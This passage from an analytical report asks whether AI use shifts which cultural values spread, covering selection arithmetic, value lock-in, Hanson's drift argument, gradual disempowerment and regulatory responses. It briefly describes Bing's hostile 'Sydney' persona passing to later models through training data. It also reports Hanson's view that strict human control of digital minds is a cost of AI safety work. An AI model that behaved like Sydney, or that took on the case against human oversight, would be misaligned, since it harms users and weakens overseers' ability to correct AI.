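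Suppose instead that AI gives its users no advantage, but each year 1% of the users who don't hold the value adopt it. After 30 years, 26% of them have adopted it. Users who didn't hold the value at the start make up 8.6% of the first group and 11.3% of the second, so the share holding the value rises by 2.2 points in the first group and 3.0 in the second. The average rises by 2.6 points, more than six times the rise from selection. Converting about one in 700 of these users each year would match the effect of selection.

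The result of selection depends mostly on the size of the advantage and the difference in adoption.

| AI use in the two groups | Rise if users gain 1% a year | Rise if users gain 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8% and 16.2% | 0.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Everyone in the first, nobody in the second | 3.0 points | 17.8 points |

A gain of 10% a year would be extraordinary, because after 30 years a user would have 17 times the influence of a non-user. But at current adoption rates, even a much larger gain couldn't raise the average above 55.6%. That would be the average if only users had influence, since 64% of them would belong to the first group and 36% to the second (0.64 × 70 + 0.36 × 30 = 55.6).

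The calculation also assumes that users have the same values as the rest of their group. If 80% of users in the first group and 40% in the second held the value, while the group averages stayed at 70% and 30%, a gain of 1% a year would raise the overall share by 1.1 points instead of 0.4. Selection within groups could therefore matter more than selection between them, since most variation in values lies within groups.

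Nobody has measured either rate over many years. The Danish study of chatbot users ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% after two years, so a gain of 1% a year is possible. Australian support for teaching children obedience fell from 39% to 18% over roughly four decades, a net loss of about 2% of its supporters each year. Conversion at 1% a year would therefore be an ordinary pace of cultural change, but no study has shown that AI changes broad values that fast.

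Wider adoption would weaken selection and strengthen conversion. If everyone in both groups used AI and gained equally from it, selection between the groups would stop. But conversion at 1% a year would raise the average by 13 points over 30 years, because it would reach everyone who didn't already hold the value.

### Catching up

An advantage that comes only from adopting AI sooner stops growing once everyone else has adopted it, however long people go on using AI. Suppose the second group follows the first group's adoption path three years behind, until everyone in both groups uses AI. With a gain of 1% a year, the first group ends up with 1.01³, or about 1.03, times the second group's influence, and the value's overall share rises by 0.3 points. With a gain of 10% a year, the share rises by 2.8 points.

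New technologies have been reaching countries faster. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies much sooner.

In a 2018 paper, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had come to adopt new technologies sooner after rich countries did, but that the gap in how intensively the two groups used them had grown. A country counts as having adopted the telephone once it has one exchange, even if most of its villages have no line for decades. According to their model, delays in adoption explain much of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use explain the growing gap in the twentieth.

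So far, AI seems to be following the same pattern, only faster. At its recent pace, the Global South is about three years behind the North in adoption, but the gap in how much people use AI looks much larger. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's share of the working-age population would predict, while people in India used it 0.27 times as much, a 17-fold difference per person. Claude is only one product, though, and many people in India may prefer a cheaper one.

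A lasting difference in how intensively groups use AI would matter more than a short delay. Suppose everyone in both groups uses AI from the start, but users in the first group gain 1% a year and those in the second gain 0.5%. After 30 years, the value's overall share has risen by 1.5 points, five times the rise from the three-year delay, and it keeps rising as long as the difference lasts. Adoption rates don't measure this difference, because they count light and heavy users alike.

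### Could a short lead have lasting effects?

Very rapid growth would make a short lead more important. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one is a year behind. If they grow at 3% a year, the one behind is about 3% smaller. If AI made both double in size every year, the one behind would be half as large as the other. Some researchers think such growth is possible once AI can do most work, including research on better AI.

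When growth slowed to 3% again, the gap would shrink back to 3%, because the second economy would still be only a year behind. The lead would have a lasting effect only if the leader used it to do something that others couldn't later undo.

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they died and their successors changed course. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that advanced AI could remove this limit by preserving the aims of a ruler or a constitution and enforcing them indefinitely. Whoever designs future AI systems might also choose the values those systems hold. If MacAskill is right, the people who lead for a few crucial years could influence values for much longer.

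Japan after the Second World War shows how much a short period of control can achieve without such technology. During the US-led Allied occupation, which lasted less than seven years, American officials drafted a constitution that renounced war and gave husbands and wives equal rights. It took effect in 1947, and nobody amended it in the following 75 years. But later governments reinterpreted the clause on war and built up substantial armed forces. An AI system that enforced the drafters' original intention could have prevented this.

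Some early choices last without anyone enforcing them, because changing them would be inconvenient for everybody. In 1884 an international conference chose the Greenwich meridian as zero longitude, partly because most ships already used charts based on it. Britain later lost its dominance at sea, but the meridian stayed. Early AI users might likewise settle which language AI agents use with one another. A convention like this can last for centuries without spreading the values of the people who chose it, as the Greenwich meridian has.

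An early lead may not last, mainly because other people can often get similar AI soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models on average. By comparison, Ngāpuhi's rivals took about seven years to match the tribe's muskets. A cheap model can also spread quickly, as DeepSeek's did in China.

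But open models don't give everyone the same amount of AI. Running millions of copies takes data centres, and the United States and China have most of the world's capacity. If power comes from running more AI than anybody else, a country can have a model as good as the leader's and still be far behind.

The small effects in the 30-year illustration don't rule out MacAskill's scenario, because the illustration assumes that users gain influence gradually. His scenario depends on one group gaining enough power to make rules for everyone else before they catch up. The winners would then probably be the few governments and companies that control the most AI, rather than the countries where the largest share of people use it.

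## Which values selection would favour in the long run

Selection that raises a value's share by less than a percentage point in thirty years could still matter if it continued for centuries. Several writers have tried to predict which values would eventually become most common. They disagree mainly about whether cultures compete for wealth, children, repetition by AI models or good teamwork with machines.

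### Values that suit the leading technology

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that people come to hold the values that suit their way of getting energy. Foragers mostly favoured equality and tolerated a good deal of violence. Farmers favoured hierarchy and tolerated less violence. People who burn fossil fuels favour equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris recalls an old man in a Greek village in 1982 who rode a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When one of a group of students asked why she wasn't riding, he said she didn't have a donkey. In Morris's view, the man had a farmer's values and the students had those of an industrial society.

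Morris told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, that the way a society gets its energy affects the benefits and drawbacks of people's choices but doesn't determine what they choose. A farming state with kings and officials could organise irrigation and raise armies, so it tended to outgrow neighbours that lacked them. The best evidence for this influence is that farmers in distant parts of the world developed similar beliefs about rulers and women despite having little contact. Farming societies still had some choice, since Athens and Sparta both lived by farming but differed greatly in their politics and treatment of women.

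Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that this pressure is weaker today. Australia could stop women from working and become poorer, but probably nobody would invade it. Morris didn't think the pressure had weakened, because people can see what they lose by holding such values and most eventually change their minds. That seems right when the loss is obvious, but the norm that came from the plough has lasted for generations among people who never ploughed.

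Morris leaves open which values AI will favour. He told Wiblin and Harris that democracies did best in the industrial age, but that authoritarian governments might make better use of AI and green energy. If China became as successful as Britain was in the nineteenth century, other countries might imitate it, as they once took up football from Britain. He also asks whether people should keep making their own decisions if algorithms would make better ones.

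Noosphere89, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, applies Morris's theory to a world where AI does all the work. The commenter expects people to accept more economic and political inequality than even farming societies did, but less inequality between men and women. The prediction about wealth has a clear mechanism, since workers nobody needs have little bargaining power. The prediction about gender is weaker, because if gender roles no longer affect output, competition does not push them in either direction.

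Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, argues that Morris overstates how far energy explains values. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had some modern values long before anyone relied on fossil fuels. Morris attributes this to the extra energy they gained through trade. Ranalli thinks a simpler explanation is that a society of merchants gives people room for initiative and demands laws that bind its rulers. He adds that values can help create the conditions that favour them, as when the egalitarian ideas of the Reformation and the Enlightenment helped industry develop. If he is right, nobody can predict the values of an AI economy from the technology alone.

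### Norms that competition no longer corrects

Robin Hanson thinks competition between cultures has become too weak to keep their norms useful. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that today's cultures change faster from within, face less selection and are more alike than those of a few centuries ago. He calls the change from within "drift" and seems to include changes that activists make on purpose as well as those that happen by chance.

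Hanson's argument doesn't apply to songs or gadgets, because one person can try a new one while her friends keep the old. Norms and status markers shared by a whole circle of friends are harder to depart from, so they improve mainly through competition between cultures. Hanson suspects that falling fertility is one result of weak competition. He expects populations to shrink and innovation to stop, after only as much further progress as past rates would produce in a little over half a century.

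A simple calculation made for this report shows how a useful norm can disappear in this way. Suppose that in each generation a share u of the cultures with the norm lose it. A share s of the cultures without it disappear, and the surviving cultures split to replace them. The norm vanishes if u is at least as large as s. If u is smaller, the share of cultures without the norm settles at u ÷ s.

| Cultures that lose the norm each generation (u) | Cultures without it that disappear each generation (s) | Long-run share without it |
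|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7% (the median rate for New Guinea clans) | 12% |
| 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 5% | 4% | 100% |

The calculation leaves out copying, which could preserve the norm. If 5% of cultures lost it each generation and 5% of those without it copied it back, half of all cultures would have it in the long run, even if no culture ever disappeared. But people tend to copy those who look successful, and the richest countries have small families. Copying may restore norms that make a country rich without restoring those that lead people to have children.

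Hanson's claim about variety is also open to doubt, at least for recent decades, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. The growth of the Amish and the Haredim suggests that selection for large families still works, though slowly.

Digital minds (human-level AIs or emulations of human brains) might bring back strong selection among cultures. Hanson reasons that people could copy these minds faster than the economy grew, so the minds' wages would fall to subsistence unless governments intervened. Poverty and war could then destroy badly adapted cultures, as they did among our ancestors. But minds modelled on ours might inherit our admiration for people who overturn norms, and cheap communication could merge their cultures into a single world culture.

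Hanson also fears that strict human control would prevent digital minds from forming cultures of their own, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work. The size of that downside depends on whether those cultures would be good for anyone. Harsh competition would make them better at surviving, but that wouldn't necessarily benefit anyone.

### Values that suit machines

Harmful customs have so far depended on people to keep them going, so a sect that starves its members soon dies out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence as a guardrail and warns that AI could remove it. If AI models produced most stories and news, chose what people saw and communicated mostly with one another, a belief could spread because it was easy for models to process and repeat, even if it harmed people.

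Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of a pattern of behaviour passing from one model to another through the web. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1, which came from a different company, behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people spread the pattern because it fascinated them, and companies modified their models to suppress it, so human choices still determined how far it spread.

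Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to test new ideas faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones. They think human culture might flourish while losing influence, and compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose peoples remain marginal within modern states.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also depend on who pays for AI services. As long as people choose which ones to buy, a model that ruins its users should lose customers, although cigarette companies have kept customers for decades despite harming them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's share of income and economic decisions to shrink, which would weaken this check. Their argument about culture is therefore much stronger if they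 are also right about the economy.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people might not notice their values changing. Sahoo defines memetic capture as AI taking over from people in producing, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell. This may be harder to notice than losing a job, because people whose wishes have changed may still feel that they are getting what they want.

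This could happen, but it would be very hard to test, because contented people might be captured or might simply have good lives. The evidence that social media algorithms can radicalise politics is more mixed than Sahoo suggests. In an experiment reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, and the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

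### Teams of people and AI

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI might come to form a new evolutionary individual, a unit that selection preserves or eliminates as a whole. One of their examples is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes merged. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, summarises their article as suggesting that as cultures absorb different AI systems, competition between cultures could turn into accelerating competition between the resulting hybrids.

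Selection could act on these combinations only if they varied, reproduced and passed on how they are organised, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed a simple way this could happen, in which parents have their AI's algorithms copied to a device for their child. For example, a family's AI might learn over thirty years how they save money, settle quarrels and choose schools. If the family prospers and has many children, and each child gets a copy, the combination of family and AI multiplies.

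Hardly anyone inherits an AI in this way today. AI companies also replace models for millions of users at once, which leaves few lasting differences between families for selection to act on. Selection seems more likely to act on firms and armies, because they keep their own data and procedures and can set up new branches that use both.

If such combinations did compete, people who let AI decide might do better than people who insisted on deciding for themselves. Many major transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy, according to a press release from the science news service idw. A liver cell, for instance, can't leave the body and live alone. But in Zhong and colleagues' simulation, groups that left most of their work to AI improved more slowly than groups that used it lightly.

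A successful combination of people and AI agents also need not have a mind. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that becoming a cognitive individual would take additional organisation. A firm made up of people and AI agents could therefore outcompete all its rivals without its success making anyone happy except its human members.

### Where the predictions conflict

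The table compares what each prediction implies.

| What cultures compete for | Values that should spread | What would weaken the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and power from the leading technology | Openness to the technology, and whatever social order suits it | People can copy the technology without the values |
| Members | Large families and strong group boundaries | Birth rates fall or more children leave |
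| Repetition by AI models | Ideas that models easily understand and pass on | People keep control of what models write and recommend |
| Good teamwork between people and AI | Willingness to hand over decisions | The AI makes costly mistakes, or rivals can easily get the same one |

No society can do best on every row. A community that asks an outside company's model how to raise its children has a weak boundary, even if it strictly vets the children's friends. Long education and demanding careers help people master new technology, but they leave less time for a large family.

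A large technology industry can coexist with a high birth rate, as it does in Israel, which has the highest birth rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A strict community that ran its own AI model could also keep outsiders' ideas away while still letting AI make many decisions.

Large families would also bring a group much less economic power if digital minds did most of the work. The Amish population takes about 22 years to double. In that time, a population of digital minds that doubled every six months would double about 44 times.

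Selection could also favour different values at different times. Enthusiastic adopters of AI might gain influence for several decades, and communities with large families might overtake them a century later if population size still mattered.

### Does winning make a value good?

Whether a value survives doesn't settle whether it is good. The Moriori renounced war, and armed invaders then devastated their society. Their values were dangerous to hold near such neighbours, but that doesn't make them wrong. Disappearing doesn't make a value good either, since human sacrifice has disappeared almost everywhere and few people consider that a loss.

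Ranalli accuses Morris of confusing two questions, which kind of society tends to win and which kind one would want to live in. Roman society lasted for centuries, but its survival did not make it good for the people it enslaved. A value's survival may still be weak evidence in its favour. If very different peoples have all kept a norm, such as honouring promises, it is probably useful, though perhaps more to rulers than to everyone else.

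The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether good values can compete even if AI reliably does what its owners want. Some competition leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both prefer peace and lower spending, so in principle they can agree to stop. Carlsmith is more worried about cases where bad values are themselves an advantage.

Suppose two shopkeepers compete, and one gives her profits to an orphanage while the other spends his on yachts. Her generosity needn't be a handicap, because she can set the same prices and stock the same goods as he does. The strategy-stealing assumption is the idea that good people can always copy their rivals' methods like this. It fails if the best method is one that good people reject. For example, if the most profitable customers are compulsive gamblers and she refuses to sell them lottery tickets, she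 makes less profit than she could.

Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while somebody who hoped to build something there wouldn't. An agreement to slow down would not appeal to the locust, because it has no other use for the resources. In a 2023 series of essays on which values will control the future, Jim Buhler made the related argument that if civilisations spread through space, those whose values favour expansion will probably control more of it.

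Perhaps nobody will ever create a locust, and Carlsmith admits that he picked the example to make the problem hard. But he thinks milder versions, such as people who don't stop to ask whether their methods cause suffering, could also gain an advantage. He allows that a world of such agents could have some value, since they would have to be highly intelligent and might be conscious. He is less hopeful that beauty or kindness to the weak would survive.

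Someone in Carlsmith's audience objected that competition can reward goodness, because sellers in a market have to please buyers. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people's wishes in proportion to their money. A market would therefore do little for people who had neither wealth nor work that anyone would pay for.

### What could restrain selection

#### Agreements between countries

Countries could agree to reserve certain decisions for humans, but each country gains by breaking the agreement, and the more valuable the forbidden use of AI, the more it gains. If restraint lowered a country's growth from 3% to 2% a year, its economy after thirty years would be about a quarter smaller than without restraint. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries held back, the countries whose people had the least control might end up with the most powerful economies.

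The Washington Naval Treaty shows what agreements can achieve and how they can fail. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which saved them a great deal of money. But they then competed to build large cruisers, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. Battleships are also easy to count, whereas it would be much harder to check whether a minister had made a decision herself or had signed what an AI model gave her.

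If Dafoe is right that competition restricts which societies survive, agreements should be most likely to help when they cover the rivals that could otherwise defeat or outgrow the societies that keep them.

#### Laws within a country

A government can restrain cultural competition within its territory. Kulveit and colleagues mention requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. They also warn that a state that could decide which AI-made culture is acceptable would gain great influence over how its citizens understand the world.

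Governments already protect some kinds of culture. Since 1996 French law has generally required music radio stations to play at least 40% of their songs in French. Some stations met the quota by repeating the same few hits, so parliament tightened the rules in 2016. The quota helped songs in French but didn't by itself produce variety, and listeners who wanted something else heard less of it on the radio.

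#### Deliberate pluralism

Sahoo proposes a more ambitious system to protect many cultures at once. Regulators would track how much of a country's culture people still make, choose and discuss with one another. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with some seats reserved for cultural communities, would set binding rules for AI. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, and an international body would coordinate the rules so that companies couldn't avoid them by moving abroad.

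One of Sahoo's measures divides the variety of AI output by the variety of human culture in the same place. Suppose AI scores 1.5 and people score 3, which gives 0.5. If people's score then falls to 2, the measure rises to 0.75, although AI output is no more varied than before. Sahoo recognises that the baseline may need adjusting. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing AI output with a fixed record of human culture from before chatbots.

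Requiring approval before release has a drawback too. Sahoo proves that a new kind of AI can't displace any human culture while it awaits approval, because nobody may release it. But the same delay would hold up a voice tutor that might have helped children learn Quechua.

#### Who would choose the values to protect?

Guaranteed seats require somebody to decide who speaks for a community. The rabbis of Ger forbid open-ended conversation with AI, while many Haredim apparently use AI every week, and each group could claim to represent Haredi values. Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies and that official lists of a community's values might fix those values in place while its members are still arguing about them. A community might also freely choose the AI culture that his system is meant to slow, and he has no fully satisfactory solution to that.

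Leaving the choice to today's majority carries a different risk, because it may permanently protect something wrong that most people now accept. Morris points out to Wiblin and Harris that an ordinary Briton of the early eighteenth century would have been deeply offended by the idea that women would one day go out to work and that nobody could own slaves. If people then had been able to protect their values permanently, they would probably have protected slavery.

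Morris prefers John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to decide what is true and good as long as they leave others the same freedom. This protects people's ability to change their minds rather than any particular set of values, but it isn't neutral. For example, a law giving every teenager private access to AI would help some of them leave strict communities and make it harder for those communities' cultures to survive.
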